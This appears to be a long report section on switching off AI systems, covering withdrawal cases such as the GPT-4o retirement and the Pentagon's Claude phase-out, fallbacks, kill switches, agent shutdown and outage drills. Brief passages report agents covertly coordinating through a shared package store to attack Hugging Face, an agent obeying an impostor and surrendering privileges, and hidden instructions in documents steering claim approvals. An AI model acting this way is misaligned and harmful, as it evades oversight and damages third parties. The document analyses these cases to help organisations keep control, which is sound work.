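Cyber-defenders probably lost more than ordinary customers. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, lost access to Mythos because they were permitted to use it through Glasswing. One source thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. About 100 security leaders signed a letter complaining that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

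How much the withdrawal mattered depends on the work. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models it tested, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws Fable had found for Amazon. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was harmless, but if the result is right, defenders doing that sort of routine work lost little. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, so teams working on the hardest problems had no equal substitute. Counting the flaws those teams found before and during the suspension would show how much they lost, but no such count seems to be public.

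Switching the models back on took much longer than switching them off. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, though customers who reached it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The safeguard also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, so some of the disruption continued after the suspension ended. Anthropic and the government had not agreed on restart criteria in advance, so they had to work them out while the models were off.

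### The US government's phase-out of Claude

Claude was much more deeply integrated into the military's work. Analysts used it for research and intelligence, and it ran inside the Maven Smart System, a data platform operated by the software company Palantir. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove some of Claude's limits, and Anthropic refused, citing concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Defense Department declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain.

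The Pentagon gave itself about six months, until the end of August, to remove Claude, and missed the deadline. In early June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). A week later it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic (Roytburg, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, 2026). It didn't add ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its general AI portal until August 31 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

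*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean account of the BBC's report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. It puts the delay at about two months, but the dates suggest closer to five weeks. The last third of the Pentagon's workflows was apparently the hardest to move, taking almost four months after the first two-thirds had taken about three and a half. That comparison is rough because the Pentagon did not explain what it counted as a workflow and was boasting about its progress during a public feud.

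Meanwhile, parts of the government adopted new Anthropic models. In April, sources told Axios that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026). Reuters could not immediately confirm this. That month the White House was also negotiating to bring Mythos Preview into other agencies, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Officials apparently saw no equivalent replacement for Mythos, although they could replace Claude for sorting intelligence reports.

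No official price for the replacement seems to be public. Stan reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026) that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that the replacement had no operational impact. Palantir sells the system in question, so he had a strong incentive to say so. He may still be right, because the Pentagon kept Claude running until something else could do its work. Kim writes in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, a commentary on the dispute, that the military's AI "never fully stopped" but only changed providers. The phase-out therefore shows how long it takes to replace a deeply embedded model, but gives little evidence of what an organization would lose by working without one.

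If officials believed that Claude endangered national security, their timetable implies they thought an immediate stop would be worse than seven months of that danger. But they may not have believed it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on August 27 a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not use a national-security label to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. In a separate ruling in September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026). If officials used the label mainly to pressure Anthropic in a contract dispute, we can't infer from the slow timetable how they weigh danger against the harm of stopping.

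### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's main model for more than a year. OpenAI gave users no notice and automatically switched their conversations to GPT-5. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, so the change mostly affected people who chatted with it directly.

GPT-5 was a better model by the usual measures, but many users wanted to keep GPT-4o, which they knew. In *"Please, don't kill the only model that feels human"* (2026), Lai analyzed 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o's habits, and others regarded it as a companion. Lai also found that giving users no choice helped turn private complaints into a collective campaign. People who post in a protest are not typical users, so the study explains why some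 users objected but not how common their objections were.

The protest worked within about a day, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to return GPT-4o to paying subscribers. He later called the sudden withdrawal a mistake. OpenAI could switch GPT-4o off whenever it liked, but in August 2025 it was not prepared to keep it off. Kim calls the ability to keep a system off once someone has stopped it "reactivation resistance".

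Keeping GPT-4o available may also have caused harm. In the months after its return, several families sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. Courts had not resolved those claims, and OpenAI had not presented the original withdrawal as a safety measure. Still, the episode shows that users' attachment can lead a company to bring back a model whose safety is in dispute.

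OpenAI went through with the second retirement of GPT-4o despite new protests. On January 29, 2026, it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates users' attachment to the model, since free users could no longer choose it at all. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be hundreds of thousands of people, but the group was small enough for OpenAI to accept its anger.

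Attachment probably grows with use, which would make an old model harder to withdraw than a new one. Kim followed 234 university students in Singapore and found that habitual AI use predicted deeper attachment later. Kim also concludes from a survey of 301 American adults that use comes before emotional closeness, but the survey questioned people only once, so it cannot establish which came first. Neither study covered GPT-4o or involved taking anyone's AI away.

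### Italy's ChatGPT ban and ordinary outages

Researchers can treat a sudden loss of access almost as an experiment, because users do not choose when it happens. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day. Access returned on April 28.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the coding output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy after it banned ChatGPT with the change in other European countries over the same days, to cancel out anything that affected all of Europe. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

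The recovery may reflect continued use of AI tools rather than Italian programmers learning to do without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that Italians turned to tools for getting around internet blocks, so some of the programmers may have regained access to ChatGPT. Others could use different AI coding tools, which the order did not cover.

A drop of 50% is also hard to believe, because ChatGPT was only four months old. Even if every programmer who used it had stopped working completely, output would have halved only if they had been producing half of the country's total. Kreitmeir and Raschky got a different result in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), using daily data on more than 36,000 users. During the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. Perhaps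 the beginners had been spending too much time on ChatGPT's bad suggestions. The ban probably disrupted some people's work for a few days, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and Ni found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023) that shares of the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares of the least exposed. Losing a chatbot for a month could hardly explain a gap that large. Investors may have feared years of strict regulation, or something else may have affected the same companies that month.

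Outages last hours rather than weeks, but they happen often enough for researchers to compare many of them. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading in American shares declined while ChatGPT was down. The decline was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, which suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to digest the news. Those investors could wait or read the news themselves, so the outages probably did them little harm.

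*When ChatGPT Is Gone* (Liu, Zhou, Huang and Li, 2024) describes an experiment with a planned withdrawal. Over a week, 61 college students worked on creative tasks, some with ChatGPT and some without. The students with ChatGPT did better for five days. When they had to work alone on the seventh day, and again a month later, their advantage disappeared, but they did no worse than the students who had never had it. Their ideas remained more alike, however. These students had also used the tool for less than a week and, like the customer-support agents studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, had kept doing the work themselves.

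### How much did depth of use, notice and substitutes matter?

| Withdrawal | Who ordered it | Notice to users | Substitute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority | Almost none | Other AI tools, ways around the block | Back after four weeks |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | None | GPT-5, at once | Back for subscribers within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | 15 days | Newer GPT-5 models | Stayed retired |
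| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | None | Older Claude models, at once | Back after 19 days |
| Claude in the US military, 2026 | President and Defense Department | About six months | Rival models, after months of work | Gone after more than seven months |

How quickly a model can be withdrawn appears to depend most on how deeply it is used. Anthropic switched off a three-day-old model within hours, while the Pentagon needed seven months to remove models that its systems had come to rely on. But the two decisions also differed in who had to deal with the consequences. The Commerce Department did not depend on Fable 5 and could ignore the inconvenience to those who did, whereas the Pentagon was disrupting its own work and allowed itself time. If somebody outside the Pentagon had cut off Claude in 90 minutes, the Pentagon would not have had that time, and the damage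 to its work is unknown.

The two retirements of GPT-4o come closest to testing whether notice matters, since the model and the company were the same. OpenAI reversed the first, which came without notice, but carried through the second after giving 15 days' notice. By then, though, fewer people used GPT-4o, its replacements had improved, and OpenAI knew what sort of protest to expect, so notice may not explain the different outcome. Organizations can also rarely give notice in an emergency. An insurer whose claims component is paying out money in error cannot wait two weeks, let alone six months, so the Pentagon's apparently smooth migration is a poor guide to how disruptive an urgent stop would be.

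A ready substitute probably prevented most of the harm in the Fable case, but whether one model can replace another depends on what people were using the old one for. Opus 4.8 could replace Fable 5 for much everyday coding but was far weaker than Mythos 5 on the hardest security work. GPT-5 could give GPT-4o's users better answers and still disappoint those who wanted GPT-4o for companionship. The military could replace Claude with rival models only after months of testing.

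Five withdrawals are too few to separate these influences, especially because nobody measured the losses consistently. All five left users with another AI model or a way back to the old one, and none is known to have affected an organization that no longer had the staff who used to do the work. An insurer without those staff or a second model ready would face a far more expensive shutdown than any of these.

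## What must take over when the AI is switched off?

When an insurer switches off the AI component that handles its claims, claims keep arriving. The insurer can pass them to people, an older model, another supplier's model, or a set of fixed rules, or it can reduce the service and let some claims wait. No fallback suits every failure, so the choice depends on why the component is off.

### Five fallbacks

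An older model is usually the quickest fallback to start, because the insurer has already written its instructions and software for it. It helps when the fault came with a newer version, but not if the supplier has an outage, goes bankrupt or has to withdraw all its models. An insurer could avoid that problem by keeping its own copy of a model with downloadable weights, though it would then need hardware to run it. Large suppliers also retire their models after roughly 12 to 18 months, according to *The Kill Switch Nobody Wired Because the Feature Never Failed*, a May 2026 engineering blog post on tianpan.co. So a shutdown plan that names a particular model may be out of date within a year or so.

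A second supplier's model keeps working when the first supplier fails, as long as the two don't depend on the same things. Suppose each supplier is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a shared cloud provider, the overlap rises to about nine and a half hours. One supplier's failure may also overload the other as customers switch over. Claude went down worldwide on March 2, 2026, because of unusually high demand, according to tianpan.co's *The Disable Switch Is the Real Product*.

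A second model can also share the first one's flaws. Perez cites a test of AI assistants in unsafe physical situations, in which the best model recognized the danger only 13.4% of the time and models from other developers did worse. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but replacing one of them with another would not have fixed the problem. An insurer might face this if a claimant uploaded a document containing a hidden instruction to approve the claim. If the first model follows such instructions, the second may too.

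Fixed rules don't use a model, so they keep working if any model fails. An insurer might automatically pay burst-pipe claims under $1,000 that come with a photograph and a plumber's bill, and send everything else to a person. Rules work only for cases their authors foresaw, and they go out of date. The same tianpan.co post warns that once a company launches an AI feature, usually no one is responsible for the older process any more, and by the time somebody needs it, its forms and rules no longer fit the business.

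People can take over from any model and handle cases that no rule covers. But there may be too few of them, and their skills decay if the AI has been doing all the work. They also need a way to open the claims files without the AI, which is easy to overlook when the AI is also their search tool.

Finally, the insurer can reduce or pause the service. It might pay only for emergency repairs and put the other claims in a queue. *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends a similar arrangement for databases, with a queue that accepts customers' requests while the main system is unavailable. The insurer still has to process the queued claims later. If 100 claims arrive each day and the component is off for three days, 300 claims pile up. If the insurer can then process 110 claims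 a day, it needs 30 days to clear the backlog, because new claims take up 100 of those 110. Pausing therefore suits short outages, or organizations with plenty of spare capacity.

| Fallback | Survives a fault in the newest model? | Survives loss of the supplier? | Survives a flaw common to many models? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, same supplier | Usually | No | No | The supplier may retire it |
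| Another supplier's model | Usually | Yes, unless both rely on the same cloud | Not reliably | Needs its own instructions and tests |
| Fixed rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Miss unusual cases and go out of date |
| People | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too few of them, or out of practice |
| Reduced or paused service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Work piles up |

None of the five helps much if the fault is outside the model. If somebody has corrupted the claims database, an older model and a set of rules will both pay the wrong amounts, though an experienced claims handler might notice the errors.

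Most fallbacks are also worse than the normal service. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes an airport where staff write flight information on whiteboards when the display boards fail. Passengers need the whiteboards to find their gates, but they are hard to read and keep current, and staff will make mistakes. An organization can limit such weaknesses by combining fallbacks. For example, it could queue claims for the first hour, then have rules and people handle the urgent ones, and move to another supplier's model only if the outage looks likely to last for weeks.

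### Shelby's framework

Few organizations have the resources for a good fallback for every AI component. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes a five-step method for deciding where to focus. Shelby, of Oxford's computer science department, wrote it for banks and other regulated firms, which already have to plan for disruption, but other organizations could use it too.

First, the organization lists its important services and every AI component each one relies on. The list should include AI inside purchased software and AI a team added to its own workflow without telling anyone. For the insurer, it should also include the fraud team's use of the claims component's risk scores.

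Next, it ranks each component by its importance to the service and by how easily something else could take over. Shelby calls a component "substitutable" if another model or supplier could replace it in reasonable time, "degradable" if the service could fall back on people or fixed rules, and "irreducible" if nothing could do the job. Tier 1 is for important components that nothing can replace. The board should know about them, and engineers should try to make them replaceable. Tier 2 is for important components that have a fallback, which the organization should rehearse. Tier 3 components are unimportant but have no replacement, so somebody should watch for other work starting to depend on them. Tier 4 components are unimportant and easy to replace, and need only ordinary monitoring.

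The third step is to set an impact tolerance, the longest or largest disruption to a service that the organization decides it can accept. Companies usually state it as a length of time, such as 48 hours without claims payments. Shelby points out that an AI component can do serious damage without going down. In his example, a bank starts lending to a new kind of customer, and its credit model keeps scoring every application on time but gets more and more of them wrong. These errors would not breach a tolerance that covers only downtime.

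He therefore wants the tolerance to cover wrong output as well, with a threshold at which the organization treats the component as failed and switches to the fallback. Suppose the insurer makes 400 payments a day and the AI starts getting 5% of them wrong. If the insurer takes ten days to notice, it will have made 200 wrong payments. If staff check 60 randomly chosen payments each day, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong payment on the first day. One mistake may not justify a shutdown, but it gives staff a reason to check more payments that afternoon. Shelby concedes that monitoring is harder when a company rents a model, because the supplier can change it without notice, but checking finished payments still works because it doesn't require access to the model.

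The fourth step is to make sure that each fallback exists. Shelby's central claim is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Companies often name human oversight as the safeguard if their AI fails. He argues that it counts only if the company employs enough people to do the work, and if they stay competent and practice often enough. A company that has dismantled the manual process has an irreducible component, even if its records still list a fallback. In one of his examples, a bank replaces its rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model and then scraps the rules. In another, a bank has an AI assistant for customers and a staffed call center behind it. The assistant is in Tier 2, but it will gradually move toward Tier 1 if the bank keeps cutting call-center staff because the assistant works well.

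A fallback that exists only on paper can lead an organization to stop a system when it should not. Suppose the shutdown cost in the insurer's plan is $0.5 million, but the people named in the plan left last year and the true cost is $4 million. In the earlier example, the chance of serious trouble after a single alarm was 4.3%. The managers would stop the component after that alarm, spending $4 million to avert about $0.87 million of expected harm.

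In the last step, the organization adds up its reliance on each supplier. An insurer might use one developer's model for claims, letters and document searches, and consider none of them critical by itself. Losing all three at once would be much worse, especially if its plan for a claims outage depends on the document search. Shelby recommends putting a software layer between the company's programs and the model, so that engineers can change suppliers without rewriting everything. Somebody still has to test whether the new model does the work properly.

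Shelby's three worked examples are invented, and he doesn't report trying the method in a real firm. Assigning a component to a category is also a judgment, so a manager who wants to avoid the board's attention could describe an irreducible component as degradable. Asking for the names of the people who would do the work tomorrow morning would expose many such cases.

### The switch

Software teams often launch a new feature behind a temporary switch, so that they can offer it to a few users first and withdraw it if something breaks. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017), a standard guide, recommends removing most launch switches within a week or two because they clutter the code. This is sensible for ordinary software, which rarely changes unless its owners change it, but a supplier can change a rented AI model at any time. The tianpan.co post on kill switches describes a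 hypothetical team that deletes the launch switch for its AI summarizer during routine tidying. Six weeks later, the supplier updates the model, the summarizer starts inventing clauses in legal documents, and the engineer on duty has no quick way to turn it off. A second, permanent switch would take little work to build. It should have its own name and owner and be exempt from the tidying.

If a switch has only "on" and "off", the engineer has to invent a fallback in the middle of the night. The same post recommends five settings. "Live" is normal operation, and "degrade" moves the work to a simpler, more dependable model. With "abstain", the component stays on but declines more cases. "Static" replaces its output with prepared text, and "off" removes the feature. For the insurer, "static" might mean a standard letter acknowledging the claim. The organization can also decide beforehand who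 may choose each setting. For example, it could let any engineer on duty choose "degrade" but require a director's approval for "off". The plan then needs a deputy or a time limit in case the director can't be reached.

Narrow switches let an organization stop only the part that is failing. The tianpan.co post on disabling features recommends one for each function, so that a document editor with a faulty image generator can keep its grammar checker. A switch can also cover one group of customers. If a state's law changed, the insurer could stop automatic payments there and leave them running elsewhere. Narrow switches are much easier to build at the start, because they require engineers to divide the software into parts that can work separately.

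Programmers also need to keep the code that runs without the AI working. Hodgson describes automated tests that run the software with a feature on and then with it off. Such tests can catch a fallback that no longer runs, but not one that is short of staff, such as a claims process that needs 20 handlers and has three.

A kill switch can itself cause an outage. On December 5, 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, used one to turn off an internal testing tool. They had used the switch safely before, but never on the type of rule that ran this tool. Cloudflare (2025) explained that the switch correctly skipped the rule, but a years-old bug caused other code to crash when it tried to read the rule's missing result. For about 25 minutes, the fault affected customers who account for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. *Code orange fail small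 complete* reports that Cloudflare has since made configuration changes safer and revised its emergency procedures.

Cloudflare normally introduces software changes gradually, but this one reached its whole network within seconds. Speed is useful in a kill switch, and the trade publication TechTarget recommends one that works within a fraction of a second. But any fault in a fast switch also spreads quickly. Engineers can reduce that risk by testing the switch beforehand on every function it controls, and by using the narrowest switch that will contain the problem.

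Some switches to the fallback should happen automatically. A circuit breaker is software that monitors calls to a model and sends the work to the fallback when a limit is crossed. One common limit, according to tianpan.co, is 20% of calls failing within 60 seconds. Breakers can also respond to long delays or high spending. After a pause, the breaker lets a few calls through as a test and returns to normal if they succeed. Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, cautions in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that their usefulness depends on the problem. Brooker also argues that retrying failed requests mostly makes things worse, because the failures often come from overload and every retry adds to it.

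A breaker that counts failed calls won't trip when a model answers promptly but wrongly, so the insurer also needs other limits, such as a cap on hourly payments. If the component usually pays out $40,000 an hour, a breaker set at $80,000 would catch a sudden run of overpayments. It would also trip after a hailstorm, when many customers have genuine claims, but with a good fallback that false alarm would do little harm.

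### Why are agents harder to stop?

A model that only drafts letters leaves little behind when it stops. An agent acts through other software, so its work is spread over several machines, often owned by different companies. Perez lists six places where someone can stop an agent. In the table, "program" means the ordinary software that carries out the model's requests.

| Where to halt the agent | What stops | What may carry on | Who usually controls it |
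|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions it has already issued | Model supplier |
| Connections to tools and services | Use of that tool | The program may retry or find another tool | Organization using the agent |
| The program's server | The program | Someone may restart the program elsewhere | Organization using the agent, or its cloud provider |
| The model's servers | Answers to requests | The program, with requests to tools already under way | Model supplier |
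| Computing hardware | Access to processors | Tasks already passed to other systems | Chip maker or regulator |
| Power supply | The equipment on that supply | Tasks already passed to other systems | Utility or data center |

Suppose the insurer's agent has approved 40 payments, booked 15 house inspections and asked a contractor to order roofing materials. If the supplier turns off the model, the payment program may still send the 40 payments. If the insurer blocks the payment program, the inspectors will still turn up. Cutting the power won't stop the inspectors or the contractor, and it may destroy the logs staff would need to find out about them.

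When agents work in groups, the channel they use to communicate is another place to intervene. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used a shared store of software components as a message board during a test that should have kept them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez notes that none of his six sites covers such a channel. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems without knowing where it came from. An organization under attack can therefore sometimes stop the harm, but it cannot shut down the agents.

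The controls should be out of the agent's reach. TechTarget recommends keeping the kill switch separate from the agent's own reasoning and instructions, so that the agent cannot disable or ignore it. Impostors must not be able to use the controls either. If an insurer's agent obeyed every convincing message, anyone could shut it down. In a case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to the name of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. It complied, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges.

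### An orderly stop

Stopping a system abruptly can itself cause harm. A chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reacting material under control, and operators who cut the power without accounting for these conditions may cause the explosion or toxic release they wanted to prevent. Engineers therefore plan the order of a shutdown and add protection such as relief valves in case it goes wrong. Safety standards for machinery also distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled halt first.

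Stopped machinery can also be dangerous if nobody secures it. On July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. With the locomotive off, the air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

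An AI claims agent can also leave work in a dangerous state. If it stops after sending a payment but before recording it, the person who takes over may pay the claim again. An agent managing hospital beds might cancel a patient's bed and stop before assigning the patient another.

No accepted standard sets the order of steps for stopping an agent. If the agent is not doing immediate damage, the organization can start by refusing new tasks and sending them to the fallback. It then lets the agent finish the tasks already under way or cancels them. Finishing makes sense when a half-done task would be worse than a possibly faulty one, as with a payment that the agent has sent but not recorded. Cancelling is better for a task that has hardly begun. The organization needs to set a deadline, perhaps ten minutes, or the agent could keep running indefinitely. TechTarget describes a related option,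 a quarantine that suspends one troublesome session or transaction queue without crashing everything else.

Next, administrators revoke the agent's credentials, meaning its passwords and digital keys. Revoking them earlier would prevent the agent from finishing or cancelling its work properly. Administrators should also look for credentials that the agent has passed to other programs, and for scheduled jobs that would restart it. They save the logs, the list of open tasks and the exact version of the model, preferably somewhere the agent cannot write. Saving records continuously is safer than waiting for the shutdown, because by then the agent may have altered them, and an emergency may leave no time to copy them.

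Staff then have to check what the agent has already done. Switching it off doesn't recall emails or undo completed payments, so staff have to write to the recipients or ask for the money back. Perez suggests reducing this work by delaying the final step of some actions. If the insurer holds large payments for 24 hours, anyone who stops the agent within a day can cancel them all. The delay would harm a family that needs a hotel tonight, so the insurer should exempt emergency payments.

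If the agent is causing serious harm, this order is too slow. Administrators should immediately revoke the credential that makes the harm possible, such as access to the payment system, even if that leaves tasks half done. They can keep the rest of the agent running briefly while they find out what it was doing, unless it could do harm in other ways too. The organization should decide beforehand which systems can tolerate an abrupt stop and which need someone ready to take over immediately.

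### When can the AI go back on?

American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes and lifted the order in November 2020. Perez notes that the order set no date for the aircraft's return. Boeing had to change the software, pilots needed new training, and each plane had to receive the required corrections before it could fly. Restart criteria for an AI component can likewise require evidence instead of setting a date. The organization should write them in advance because each hour lost during an outage gives people a reason to relax them.

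The first condition is that someone has found the cause. But sometimes not even the supplier will know exactly why a model behaved as it did, and requiring a complete explanation could then keep a useful component off forever. Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents and let flights resume once airlines had modified the battery system, before the accident investigation had finished. An insurer could similarly accept an incomplete explanation if it has blocked every plausible route to the harm, for example by removing the agent's ability to make payments.

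The component must then pass behavioral tests. The tests should include the cases that went wrong, variations on them and a large sample of ordinary work, because a repair can cause new faults, as Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 did. Passing a few dozen cases is weak evidence about rare errors. To be 95% confident that the component makes a serious error in fewer than one claim in 1,000, the insurer would need about 3,000 randomly chosen claims with no serious errors. At 100 claims a day, that would take a month of live work, although old claims with known answers could provide part of the sample sooner.

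For that month, the component can give advice while people make every decision. The fallback staff therefore have to stay on after the repair is finished, and the shutdown cost should include their wages. But people who see the AI's recommendation first may simply agree with it (automation bias). In at least some cases, the claims handler should decide before seeing the recommendation, so that the insurer can compare two independent answers. If the results are good, the insurer can give functions back to the component one at a time, beginning with letters and leaving payments until last. Hodgson describes starting new features with 1% of users, and the insurer could similarly start the component with 1% of payments while people handle the rest.

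## What have outage drills achieved in other fields?

An organization can't be sure its fallback works until it has used it. Netflix (2011) compared the problem to a spare tire. Drivers who carry one may not know whether it is inflated or remember how to fit it. They could find out by puncturing a tire every Sunday and changing it, but that would be a lot of trouble. Software engineers can break a server on purpose with little trouble, and some internet companies have done so for well over a decade. Hospitals, trading firms and oil platforms also have to prepare for losing machines they rely on.

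### Chaos engineering

Chaos engineering means causing controlled failures in a running system to test whether it copes. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes how Netflix does this. Engineers first choose a measurement that shows whether the service is working normally. Netflix counts how many people successfully start a video each second, a number that rises and falls predictably over the day. The engineers predict that this number will stay normal despite some realistic failure, such as a crashed server. They then cause the failure for a small group of users and compare them with a control group that has normal service. If the numbers differ, the engineers have found a weakness to repair.

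Netflix has a bookmark service that records where each viewer stopped watching. If it fails, videos should start from the beginning. To test this, engineers could block the service for one group of users and leave it on for another of the same size. Suppose each group normally starts about 1,000 videos a minute. If the group without bookmarks starts 990, the difference is probably chance. If it starts 700, many people can't watch anything without the bookmark service, which Netflix thought was optional.

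Basiri and colleagues prefer to experiment on Netflix's live service because no test copy behaves exactly like it. They automate the experiments and keep repeating them because engineers change the software hundreds of times a day, which soon makes old results unreliable. Netflix could not switch off a whole region of Amazon's data centers, so about once a month it simulated a region's failure by sending that region's users elsewhere.

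*Chaos Engineering*, a short O'Reilly book by the Netflix team, advises engineers to fix a known weakness before running an experiment that is certain to fail because of it. By the same reasoning, an insurer with three claims handlers to do the work of 20 doesn't need a drill to learn that its fallback is understaffed.

### Chaos Monkey

Netflix's first tool of this kind, Chaos Monkey, shut down servers at random. The company had moved from its own data center to Amazon's cloud, where servers disappeared more often, and engineers were getting up at night to restore the service. Ariel Tseitlin, then Netflix's director of cloud solutions, described the tool in ACM Queue in 2013. Every hour it listed the running services and randomly selected which servers to shut down. Each team could change the odds for its own servers or opt out. Chaos Monkey ran only during working hours, when engineers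 could deal with the results. Tseitlin also wrote that a company must halt such tools during a real incident, because they would further weaken a system already under strain.

Chaos Monkey soon exposed weaknesses in Netflix's systems. One was a hand-patched server that synchronized some of the company's network address settings, according to Computer magazine. Such a server is hard to replace if nobody has recorded the patches.

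Netflix's drills also changed how its engineers worked. According to *What Chaos Engineering Is and Isn't*, Netflix let teams choose how to protect their services, as long as they did it. The drills turned server failure from a remote possibility into something likely to happen to an engineer's own service soon, in front of colleagues. Basiri and colleagues write that by 2017 every Netflix engineer routinely designed services to survive the loss of a server. They belonged to the team that ran these experiments, so they were hardly neutral, but the engineers' incentive was direct enough to make the claim believable.

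Netflix had more trouble with failures that leave a server running badly. It built Latency Monkey, a tool to slow down servers' responses, but Hochstein (2018) recalls in *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix* that it was too dangerous to use. He and his colleagues later built a system that caused failures only for chosen users, compared them with a control group, and stopped automatically within five minutes if something went wrong. These precautions required more software, which could also break, and one of Hochstein's slides shows an error in the code meant to inject failures.

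Hochstein found that teams rarely volunteer to run outage experiments. His group helped several teams run them, but those teams did not continue on their own, so his group started generating experiments automatically. An organization that wants regular shutdown drills probably can't leave them to the teams whose work they disrupt.

### Why Google shut down a service that worked

Chaos Monkey tests whether a system survives a common failure, while Google deliberately took its Chubby service offline to stop other teams from relying on it too much.

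Chubby is Google's lock service. A lock lets only the program that holds it do a certain job, while the others wait. Programs on thousands of computers use Chubby to agree on which of them is in charge and to look up small but important files, such as lists of where other programs are running. Google keeps copies of the global version in distant places, so it almost never fails completely.

This reliability caused trouble, as Marc Alvidrez describes in *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. Global outages of Chubby were so rare that other teams built services that could not work without it. When Chubby did fail, those services failed too, and the public often noticed.

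Google had already tried to prevent this with advice. By 2006, engineers were reviewing other teams' plans for using Chubby, giving them code that shielded their programs from short interruptions, and studying each outage to find programs that reacted badly. But developers rarely thought about failure and tended to treat Chubby as always available. One team built a system in which hundreds of machines spent tens of minutes recovering whenever Chubby changed its main server, which could take as little as 14 seconds. Reviews often missed such problems because teams could not foresee how people would use their services later.

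So Google began taking Chubby down on purpose. Chubby has a reliability target, called a service level objective. If the target were 99.9% availability, the service could be down for about 130 minutes in a 90-day quarter. If real failures had used only ten of those minutes, engineers could use some of the rest for a deliberate outage. Google wants Chubby to meet its target without greatly exceeding it, so engineers cause an outage in any quarter when real failures have not already pushed availability below the target.

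The planned outages limit how much hidden dependence can build up. Suppose teams add six services a quarter that cannot run without Chubby, and Chubby fails on its own once every three years. By the time it fails, 72 fragile services may go down together, perhaps at night. With a planned outage every quarter, about six go down at a time, while the engineers who caused the outage are watching and can end it. If teams repair each service after it fails, Google makes 72 repairs either way, but a repair is easier soon after the dependency is added, because the team still remembers how it works and has built little on top of it.

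Google can plan an outage of Chubby, its lock service, without a complete list of the services that depend on it. Sculley and colleagues warned that the owners of a machine-learning model may not know who uses its output. A planned outage reveals these users quickly, because their software stops working and they complain.

The outages should also discourage fragile designs. A team that expects Chubby to go down sometime in the next three months has a reason to build a fallback before launch. The published target probably helps, because a team whose service fails while Chubby is still within its target cannot easily blame Chubby's engineers.

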